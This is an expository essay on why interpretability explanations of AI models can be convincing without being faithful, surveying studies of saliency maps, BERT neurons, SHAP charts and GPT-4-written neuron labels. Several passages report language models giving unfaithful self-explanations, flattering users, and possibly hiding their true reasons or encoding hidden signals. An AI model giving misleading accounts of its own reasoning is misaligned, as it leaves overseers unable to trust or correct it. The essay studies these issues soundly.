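# Interpretability explanations that persuade researchers without being faithful

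## Accurate explanations and convincing ones

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model behaves as it does. Language models learn their behaviour from data, so researchers have to work out afterwards what rules they follow. The resulting explanations include highlighted words in a text, short descriptions of parts of the network, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer (its chain of thought), and the account a model gives when asked why it answered as it did (a self-explanation). Developers use them to find faults, auditors to look for bias, and users to decide whether to rely on an output. All of these uses need the explanation to be accurate, but readers can usually tell only whether it is convincing.

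In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 a dilemma about a self-driving car. If the car carried straight on, it would hit a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerved, it would kill four women with the same occupations who were crossing on a red signal. Both models chose to hit the barrier. Claude Opus 4.5 explained that the two groups were equal in number and profession, so the car should not take active measures that harm people. GPT-5.2 similarly argued against deliberately swerving into a crosswalk. A reader who accepts this reasoning would expect the same choice whoever is in the car, but when the researchers swapped the sexes and changed nothing else, both models chose to swerve.

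A rule against swerving did not decide those answers. The researchers picked this case out of thousands and took only one answer per question from each model, so chance may account for part of the reversal. Even then, the explanation would still be wrong, because it attributes the answers to a principle of inaction.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier work on language software had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its readers. The explanation of the swerving car is plausible but has little faithfulness. A full printout of a network's arithmetic would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody, because nobody could follow it.

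A faithful explanation of a language model accurately describes the arithmetic the model performs. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for its input text, which researchers call an activation. They look in activations for features, which are directions or single units that they treat as representing one concept, such as legal language or a particular city. The concept is the researcher's interpretation of the numbers the model computed, and that interpretation can be plausible but wrong.

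Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the difference between accurate and convincing explanations is a text generator. Suppose a developer has a working classifier for product reviews and wants it to explain its decisions. She adds a second component that writes explanations, and trains it on explanations that people wrote for similar decisions. Training rewards the generator for text that resembles what a person would have written, but never compares that text with the classifier's computation. If the classifier actually relies on the length of the review, the generator will still write about the customer's opinion of the product, because people write about that. The usual word for such output is confabulation, which means a fluent false account that need not involve any intent to deceive.

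How much an unfaithful explanation matters depends on who reads it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would give legal weight to reasons that played no part in the prediction.

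### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

Asking people whether an explanation is faithful does not work. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility instead.

Measuring whether explanations help people do a task also fails to show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent which words affected the model's answer.

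The remaining option is to test the model itself. Researchers can record every activation, but the recordings do not show which activations were the reason for the output. Because nobody can observe the decision process directly, each test measures a proxy and rests on its own assumptions, as Sun (2026) argues in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen. The tests fall into four main types.

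- Researchers can intervene on the inside, by altering the activations or erasing the stored knowledge that an explanation points to, and check whether the answer changes.
- They can change the input, for example by deleting the supposedly decisive words or planting a hint, and check whether the explanation accounts for what the model then does.
- They can use the explanation to predict new behaviour, on the idea that an observer who has read a faithful explanation should guess the model's answers to related questions better than one who has not.
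- They can compare the explanation with a known answer, in a model or task built so that the cause of the behaviour is no mystery.

Each type of faithfulness test has a weakness. Redundancy complicates interventions on a network's internals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes networks in which several pathways can each produce the same behaviour, so when researchers disable one, another takes over, and several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. Tests that erase knowledge are imprecise. Sun cites work in which erasing irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the faithfulness scores substantially.

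Tests that change the input rely on three assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) identified in the literature without endorsing them. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that none of these assumptions fits today's language models well. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Removing a comma can change its output, so inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model. And a model may keep predicting the sentiment of a text after a researcher has deleted every word that expresses sentiment,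 because it relies on what it learned in training.

Prediction tests avoid some of this by asking a more practical question. Mayne and colleagues had five language models play the observer, and they scored explanations by the share of the observers' errors that the explanation removed:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

An observer whose accuracy rises from 80% to 85% makes a quarter fewer errors, a gain of 25%. Across 18 models the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations carried information about the models' behaviour. On the same questions, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong guess. The gain can be positive despite these failures because it is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular explanation is accurate. The gain also depends heavily on which related questions the researchers choose.

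Testing explanations against known answers is the strongest check available where researchers can construct such answers. Sun cautions that the "truth" in these tests is specific to the constructed task and may not carry over to ordinary models and tasks.

Sun and her co-authors tested whether different families of faithfulness measures agree. They trained models to do better on one measure of the faithfulness of written reasoning, but scores on the other measures did not consistently improve. The statement that an explanation "is faithful" is therefore incomplete without the name of the test used.

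One easy check is to run an interpretability method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *Dead Salmons* lists a wide range of methods that fail this check by returning plausible-looking explanations. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found, using a standard analysis of the time, brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion.

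*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. In many settings, automatic scores for how interpretable the features were turned out similar for trained language models and models with random weights. A method that does no better on a trained model than on a random one reveals little about what the trained model learned, though doing better does not prove that the method is faithful.

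Faithfulness is still a meaningful idea, even though any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. That seems right, but it also means that explanations can become less faithful gradually, in ways that are hard to notice.

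### Three routes towards plausibility

Optimization pressure is any process, whether training or selection by researchers, that favours explanations scoring higher on some measure. If the measure depends on what people find convincing, explanations will become more convincing even when everyone involved wants accuracy. This can happen through imitation, selection or reward.

The text generator learns to imitate human explanations. Its output has no link to the model being explained, and a deeper problem is that the human explanations are often themselves stories people tell afterwards to justify what they did. A system that learns from them learns the conventions of justification, including which reasons are respectable to mention. Human explanations are also a common standard in evaluation. According to Herrewijnen and colleagues, most studies of plausibility either ask people for ratings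 or compare a model's explanation with one that a person wrote.

Selection can favor persuasive explanations over faithful ones even when no method is trained to persuade. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some faithfulness to be more plausible to readers by suiting their preferences and expectations. If researchers judge methods by how well users like or understand the output, methods that match users' expectations will score well, journals will publish them, and other researchers will build on them. Over several rounds, the surviving methods will gradually come to fit human readers better than they fit models, even if everyone involved is honest.

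Herman offered this as an argument, without data. The data published since then are mixed. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 47.1% cited popularity as a reason for choosing a method, and 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. To check the results, 44.1% compared explanations with expert knowledge, while 23.5% either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Comparison with expert knowledge is the kind of filter Herman worried about. If a model reaches its answer by a path no expert would take, a faithful explanation fails the check and a conventional one passes.

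The same researchers used a language model to classify 617 papers from major machine-learning conferences. By its classification, 56% claimed some evaluation of faithfulness and only 11% included a user study. Formal user studies are therefore too rare to be the main way the field selects convincing explanations. It seems more likely that researchers informally keep whatever looks right to an expert, although 34 people is a small sample on which to base that conclusion.

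Developers train language models to give responses that people find helpful, and the models tend to agree with or flatter their users. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that both are among the reasons models' self-explanations are so plausible, and they cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

Deliberate deception differs from all three. It requires a system that in some sense has the true reason available and gives a false one because of its effect on the reader. The text generator never had access to the true reason. In Herman's scenario, the pressure acts on a research field. A model that people reward for agreeable explanations can learn the style without keeping any record of what the style leaves out.

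Mayne and colleagues found that when models guessed a person's income, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sensitive characteristics such as race, sex or age made almost no difference. If the models were hiding embarrassing reasons, misleading explanations should have clustered around the sensitive characteristics. The researchers think the models mainly had trouble putting into words how the most relevant facts combine. In moral dilemmas like the one with the car, socially loaded features did raise the risk of a misleading explanation, by about a tenth. The models had no clear incentive to mislead, so these results do not establish what a model with such an incentive would do.

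### How an accurate explanation can mislead

Even if a researcher avoids all three routes and produces an explanation that is accurate as far as it goes, the reader may still come away with a false belief. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, made this case with a type of classifier in which a selector picks out some words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input. That use of "faithful" is narrower than the one adopted above, since it covers the predictor's input but not how the selector chose it.

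Their example is an invented film review. The reviewer found a film about the history of Iran interesting and was "disappointed" only that it was so short. The classifier wrongly labels the review negative because of the word "Iran", and replacing it with "Hawaii" makes the label positive. The classifier has a selector, which highlights words, and a predictor, which labels the review from the highlighted words. The developers trained the selector to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid citing a country's name as grounds for a bad review. The selector therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed", and the predictor then labels the review negative. The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received, but a reader will conclude that the system misinterpreted "disappointed" and won't look for a bias against Iran.

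Jacovi and Goldberg call this an incentive for the model to lie, but "lie" is a stronger word than necessary for this example, because imitation is enough to produce the whole effect.

They also looked for hidden signals in real systems. For three published designs, they discarded the words, kept only the pattern of positions the selector had highlighted, and trained a separate classifier to recover the system's decision from that pattern. For one design, the classifier was right 69% of the time on film reviews with two possible labels, where guessing would give 50%, and 41% of the time on news articles with four topics, where guessing would give 25%. For a second design, it was right 42% of the time on the same articles. Its accuracy on the remaining combinations of design and task ranged from barely above chance to about twice the chance rate. The pattern therefore carried information that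 no reader would think to look for, but they acknowledge that the experiment does not prove that the predictor used it.

Social science distinguishes causal attribution, an account of which events led to which, from social attribution, the intention an observer reads into those events. This distinction helps describe how an accurate explanation can mislead. Someone who sees a highlighted passage tends to assume that the system first summarised the text and then based its decision on the summary. If the system actually decided first and then chose words to fit, the causal account can be completely correct while the reader misunderstands how the system reached its decision. An explanation therefore has to be accurate and work the way its reader assumes.

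Making explanations more plausible would not close this gap. A person who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, but an explainer designed for plausibility produces a justification. Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the order of operations. The predictor makes a decision from the whole text, the selector then looks for words that would lead to the same decision on their own, and a final step verifies that they do. The highlight then means only that these words support the decision, which the procedure guarantees. Such a system could still highlight "disappointed" in the Iran review, since that word alone may well be enough for a negative label. Readers need to know that the highlight is supporting evidence and that the cause of the decision may lie elsewhere in the text.

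## How researchers misread explanations

Interpretability researchers can misread explanations in the same ways as anyone else when they look at a list of sentences, a coloured image or a chart and decide what it shows about a model. Four studies from 2018 to 2024 documented such errors. In two of them, researchers examined methods that their own field relied on. In the other two, they observed how people use and judge explanations. Later work has qualified some of the findings.

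### Patterns in a neuron's strongest examples

A common way to find out what a neuron does is to run a lot of text through the model, collect the sentences that activate the neuron most, and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, a 2018 language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as one neuron. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 was most active for those about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, it was most active for those that opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. On sentences from novels, the top examples described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who saw only one of these lists would have had grounds to label the neuron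 confidently, but each list suggests an unrelated label.

To see how common this was, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from the Quora questions, two samples of Wikipedia, and the novels. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set held either the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers), or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were strong examples or random ones.

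| Source of the ten sentences | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Neither found a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns were mostly real, in the sense that the examples did share something, such as ten questions that were all about songs. But it is a mistake to conclude from this that the neuron detects songs. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is very weak evidence that a particular neuron has a meaning of its own. The patterns also changed with the text, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four bodies of text.

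The explanation is geometric. BERT's 768 numbers place each sentence at a point in a space with 768 dimensions. A sentence's score in any direction is the dot product of its numbers, *e*, with the numbers that define the direction, *v*:

score = e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ + … + e₇₆₈v₇₆₈

For a neuron, *v* is 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, so the score is that neuron's activation. The strongest examples are the points furthest along the chosen direction.

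Two properties of this space produce the illusion. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the few points farthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a subject. The four bodies of text also occupy different regions of the space, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's source with high accuracy from its 768 numbers alone. The Quora sentences farthest along a direction are therefore about a different subject from the Wikipedia sentences farthest along it.

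Suppose someone lists the ten northernmost houses in Norway and finds that they all belong to fishing families, then does the same for Italy and finds ten Alpine farms. Both patterns are real, but "north" means neither fishing nor farming. The patterns appear because neighbouring houses are alike and the northern edges of the two countries are different kinds of places.

Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this account by comparing how close the strongest examples were to each other with how close each was to its nearest neighbours in the whole space. If the examples form a local cluster, the two sets of measurements should overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, although it was not statistically significant in two of the four bodies of text taken alone.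 The result supports the geometric account, but because both scores are very low, it doesn't show how much of the illusion the account explains.

A few unusual sentences also recurred as top examples. One, a Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, appeared for 56 neurons. These outliers were not the main cause of the illusion, because it persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of the Quora sentences.

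Some of the patterns came from the annotators. People tend to see patterns in noise, and the random sets measure this tendency directly. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of those sets, and at least one did in 52%. Some of these patterns may have been genuine, since each body of text leans towards certain topics. But the average number of patterns recorded per set also varied by annotator, from 0.56 to 1.6. The paper describes the annotation in the first person, so the six annotators apparently belonged to the research team. If so, this is direct evidence that interpretability researchers see patterns in noise, though it comes from one small group.

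The study did find evidence of real meaning in BERT's neurons. The researchers divided each neuron's activation range into fifths and counted how often particular words appeared in each. Within a single body of text, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the range for between 23% and 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four bodies of text, but that is still far more than chance would produce. Some neurons track something general, but a reader who sees only the top ten sentences cannot easily distinguish them from the rest.

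The team recommended testing every interpretation on several bodies of text, and some later researchers have done so. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used examples from at least two parts of a large mixed collection of text for each neuron. It also chose neurons that help predict one particular next word, since such neurons should behave more consistently. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activation in only one kind of text, and it leaves the rest of each neuron's activation range for future work.

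BERT is small by current standards, and many researchers now study sparse autoencoder features instead of single neurons. But the geometric argument still applies wherever similar texts lie close together and the interpreter reads only the strongest examples from one source.

### Heat maps that survive random weights

People who read explanations of image classifiers usually expect to see a particular pattern, unlike the annotators of BERT's neurons, who had none in mind when they began. If a network labels a photograph "bird", readers expect the explanation to highlight the bird, and when it does, that looks like confirmation that the network works properly. This is an example of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and accept evidence that fits what one already believes.

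Researchers usually explain an image classifier's output with a saliency map, a heat map that colours each pixel by its supposed importance to the classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the map at each step. A map that explains what the network learned should then change substantially. They ran this test on a large network trained on photographs and on smaller ones trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

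The simplest heat map is the gradient, which measures how much the score *S* for a class would change if each pixel *x* changed slightly:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Gradient maps changed when the network's weights changed. So did maps from GradCAM, which marks coarser regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, produced the same maps no matter how much of the network the researchers had destroyed. Maps from a combination of GradCAM and guided backpropagation didn't change either.

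Other methods gave mixed results. Two of them, integrated gradients and "gradient times input", multiply the gradient by the picture, exactly or approximately. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the classification, were scrambled almost immediately. A numerical comparison of the signed maps detected this, but a person looking at the pictures could easily miss it. The outline survives because multiplying a photograph by random noise gives a noisy version of the photograph. On a handwritten digit with a black background, every background pixel is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the network computes.

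Guided backpropagation's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a tiny network to show how this can happen. The network slides one small filter across the image and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. Across a uniform patch of sky, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At the edge of a wing, the pattern changes and so does the gradient. Edges therefore show up in the heat map even if the filter is random.

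In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels in the training data, so that the network could only memorize them. It reached more than 95% accuracy on the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each digit. The researchers gave the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation looks the same after the diagnoses are randomized, it cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

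The paper names confirmation bias as a risk for people who see highlighted edges. It shows that a heat map can match a reader's expectations without depending on what the network learned, but the study had no human participants, so it couldn't measure how often readers are misled. However, many people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey checked explanations against expert knowledge. Guided backpropagation would often pass that check, because it highlights the bird, which is where experts look too.

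Guided backpropagation may be more useful than the 2018 results implied. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomization test depends on the images. In a photograph with one large object, a heat map has little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything. Guided backpropagation passed a modified test that used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The modified test also has limits, because nobody knows the correct heat map for an ordinary image, according to the paper.

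Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier and found that randomizing the weights changed the heat maps considerably. The authors took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but a method can pass the check without being faithful. Heap and colleagues used a version of the same test when they compared trained and random language models.

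### Confident readings of charts

Some studies have given people explanations and observed how they used them. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested data scientists with two widely used tools. One, InterpretML, builds a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, such as age or education, so its charts show the model's own components. The other, SHAP, explains a more complicated model after training by dividing the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

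The researchers first observed eleven people at a large technology company exploring a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The task covered six common problems, several of which the researchers had planted in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, as can happen when someone fills in missing values carelessly. The model learned that people aged 38 were especially likely to be high earners, and the charts showed a spike at that age.

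Four of the eleven participants noticed something odd about the spike, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 and the reasonableness of the explanations at 5.0, on a scale from 1 to 7.

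One participant said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The chart accurately showed what the model had learned, but the participant mistook this for a fact about incomes. Another participant ran a statistical test on the data, saw that the result matched SHAP's for age, and concluded that nothing was wrong. The test used the same corrupted ages as the model, so it was not an independent check. Both responses fit confirmation bias, since each participant found a reason to accept a result that should have raised doubts.

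Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models, and asked what the axes of each chart represented. 5.6% of participants correctly explained the score on the axis for the charts that explained a single prediction, and 1.9% did for each of the other two kinds of chart. Roughly half did not understand the score at all, and many others only repeated the title of the axis.

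Psychologists call a related effect the illusion of explanatory depth. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and toilets, then had them write out how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. The data scientists showed a similar gap between confidence and the ability to explain, but Kaur and colleagues did not ask them to rate their understanding again after the question about the axes, so the survey did not fully test for the illusion.

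Survey respondents' confidence also had some basis. Those who answered questions about the charts correctly tended to be more confident in their understanding, with a correlation of 0.49. But these questions included naming the third most important input, which requires only finding the third-longest bar. A reader can do that correctly and confidently without knowing what bar length measures.

About half of the survey participants saw manipulated charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared to matter most. These participants were less confident that the underlying model was reasonable, so they were not accepting the charts blindly. However, they did not differ detectably from people who saw the genuine charts in their confidence in the explanations, their willingness to deploy the model or their tendency to voice suspicion.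 Across all groups, only 18.3% of participants gave the model a low rating for deployment. One participant who had seen manipulated charts wrote that being married, white and college-educated pointed to a high income, "which makes actual sense".

Some people trusted the tools for reasons unrelated to their output. Several said a popular, publicly available tool was presumably doing something right. Another, who had never used software that displayed a model in this way, trusted the tool more because it seemed "very transparent". An attractive display can therefore increase people's trust without helping them understand the model.

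### Trust in numbers

Numbers can also make an explanation seem trustworthy. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived several types of explanation, measuring their perceptions on five dimensions and analysing their comments to see how they interpreted the explanations. Both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers and tended to trust a numerical explanation because it was numerical.

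In a report on an early version of the study for the news site Synced, He (2021) wrote that the two groups also disagreed about what made an explanation seem human, though both liked explanations that did. Both groups also found value in explanations beyond the uses their designers had intended. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, some participants similarly expected the tools to check automatically for unfair outcomes, which no interpretability tool could do.

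Ehsan and colleagues' participants with an AI background were not necessarily interpretability researchers, so any conclusion about interpretability researchers is an inference. This inference is plausible because interpretability papers are full of numerical scores. People who work with these scores every day should know their weaknesses better than most, but may also be used to relying on them. Studies of persuasive self-explanations cited by Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that fluent prose may create trust in the same way, but those findings are not specific to interpretability researchers either.

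### Whether experience protects readers

Experience seems to help with some of these errors. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model, and were less confident that the explanations and the model were reasonable. The researchers call the two correlations with confidence strong, but they were −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounted for about 3% and 7% of the variation in confidence. The researchers also did not preregister these analyses, so the results are best treated as suggestive.

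In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found that experienced users make different mistakes. They watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to explore a model that predicted who survived the Titanic. The novices built their analysis around the charts and tended to treat them as the truth. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, then decided that a new case agreed with it. Women survived far more often, as another novice correctly read from the charts.

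The experts were sceptical of SHAP and often ignored it. They arrived with hypotheses, looked at a few charts and preferred to run their own code. This kept them from trusting SHAP too much, but several wrongly blamed it for problems in the data or the model. Only two saw that the charts could help to find such problems. Many experts also stopped consulting the charts once they felt they understood enough, and then relied on their early impressions. One described looking at explanations and trying "to justify it against my intuition".

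On ten questions about the data and model, the novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. Individual scores varied so widely that, with only 23 people, this gap may well be due to chance. Both groups were equally confident, at about 6 out of 7, which is the more useful result. Nobody in the study was older than 30, and the experts specialized in data science rather than interpretability.

Interpretability researchers probably resemble these experts more than the novices. They understand their tools far better than most of the people Kaur and colleagues surveyed, so they should be less likely to misread an axis. But they start with hypotheses and often have a personal stake in a method, and they may scrutinize an explanation less when it confirms their hypothesis than when it contradicts it. This is an inference from how other technical readers behave. Of the studies described here, only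 the BERT study seems to have tested interpretability researchers directly, and its clearest result about them concerns patterns in noise.

### How experts correct one another

One could reply that science does not depend on unbiased individuals, because researchers check each other's work. Interpretability researchers discovered several of these illusions themselves. Bolukbasi and colleagues were looking for meaningful neurons, and their pilot experiments on one body of text suggested clear meanings for many. They discovered the problem when they tried to confirm those meanings on a second body of text. Adebayo and colleagues worked on explanation methods, and other specialists later challenged their test too. The field also argued over whether attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other words in a text, could explain the model's answers. *Understanding AI from the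 Inside*, a large survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces that debate to 2019, when researchers were already publishing visualizations of attention.

This is a good reply, and it rules out the view that experts are helplessly fooled by whatever looks convincing. But researchers found the illusions by changing the text or randomizing the weights and checking whether the explanation changed as it should, not by studying the same neuron's examples or the same heat map more carefully. They could correct the mistakes because the results of these tests did not depend on how convincing the explanation looked.

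In the study of BERT, the two annotators disagreed about only 8% of the neurons, compared with 38% of the random sets. They agreed most often when the pattern was clear but revealed little about the neuron. Experts can therefore agree because they share a way of reading, so adding more readers would not have been enough to show that the reading was right.

Correction can also be slow. Guided backpropagation dates from 2014, and the randomization tests appeared in 2018. By then, another team had used guided backpropagation in a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound images. The 2021 paper showed three years later that the tests had their own weakness. The known corrections include only cases in which somebody thought of a suitable test, so they are little help in estimating how many illusions remain undiscovered.

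Researchers now discuss this problem openly. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for AI safety. They also point to recent calls for reproducible and falsifiable claims, and propose a common framework for evaluating them.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that unexamined assumptions about what makes a good explanation may be guiding experiments. Their example is feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, which may divide the same activations into a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the settings a researcher chooses. There is no principled way to decide which division is right. Researchers often treat this as a defect because they assume that each network has one true set of features. Williams and colleagues think that different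 divisions may suit different purposes, as biologists study both cells and whole organs without asking which is more real. If they are right, two teams could agree on a set of features because both assume there is one true set, and repeating the experiment would not reveal the mistake.

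## Labels for neurons and features written by language models

GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders with far more features than that. Nobody can read the examples that activate each one most strongly, so language models now do much of this reading and write a short label describing what each neuron or feature responds to. A program then grades the label by comparing it with recorded activations. The grade therefore shouldn't depend on how convincing the label sounds, though how far that holds depends on which activations the program uses.

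### How a label gets its score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, describe how the procedure works:

1. The researchers run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and record how active the neuron is on each token, which is a word or part of a word. They keep the 20 texts that activate it most.
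2. GPT-4 reads these texts together with the activations and writes a short label.
3. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It receives the label and some texts without their activations, and predicts how active the neuron is on each token.
4. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones, and the correlation between them is the label's score.

One label, which the technology news site The Decoder reproduced, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". If *a* stands for the real activations and *s* for the simulated ones, the score is:

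score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) ÷ √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means they are unrelated to it.

Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding score, which measured how much GPT-2's next-token predictions changed when they replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, because it depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron. It took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

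Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activations to predict. The team therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of random texts and the texts that activate the neuron most strongly.

According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, the vast majority of labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. The low scores are evidence that the scoring method measures more than fluency, since GPT-4 can write a fluent label for any neuron.

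The researchers also considered whether a label might contain a code that only another model could read. To check, they asked people which labels they preferred, and people preferred the ones with high scores. This result makes hidden codes less likely, but it provides little evidence of faithfulness because people's preferences measure plausibility.

### A broad label with a high score

Leo Gao, of the OpenAI team, discovered a "don't stop" neuron in GPT-2 and was the first to notice that the labels were too broad. A simplified version of such a neuron shows why the score may not reveal that a label is too broad. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 10 on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't" and 0 everywhere else, and GPT-4 labels it 'the word "stop"'. For simplicity, each text below has a single value, its highest activation.

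| Texts used for scoring | Real activation | Prediction from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Five strongest examples, all with "don't stop" or "won't stop" | 10 | 10 |
| Five random texts, none with "stop" | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is exactly 1, even though the label is wrong for bus stops and for people who stop for lunch, because none of the ten texts mentions either. If one text in 100 uses "stop" in some other way, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. Even if one does, nine of the ten predictions are right and the correlation is 0.82, still above the 0.8 threshold.

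Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) made the same argument in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* about an imaginary neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". A fairer test would use the texts most likely to expose the mistake. With ten texts about not stopping and ten about bus stops, half of the label's predictions would be wrong.

### Testing the highest-scoring labels

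Huang and colleagues tried this kind of test on real labels. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6% of OpenAI's collection. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covered and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them. They then calculated two rates:

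precision = texts that fit the label and activate the neuron ÷ all texts that fit the label

recall = texts that fit the label and activate the neuron ÷ all texts that activate the neuron

On average, the neurons were inactive on about a third of the texts that fitted their labels (precision 0.64), and half of the texts that activated them did not fit (recall 0.50). A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on the word "Thursday".

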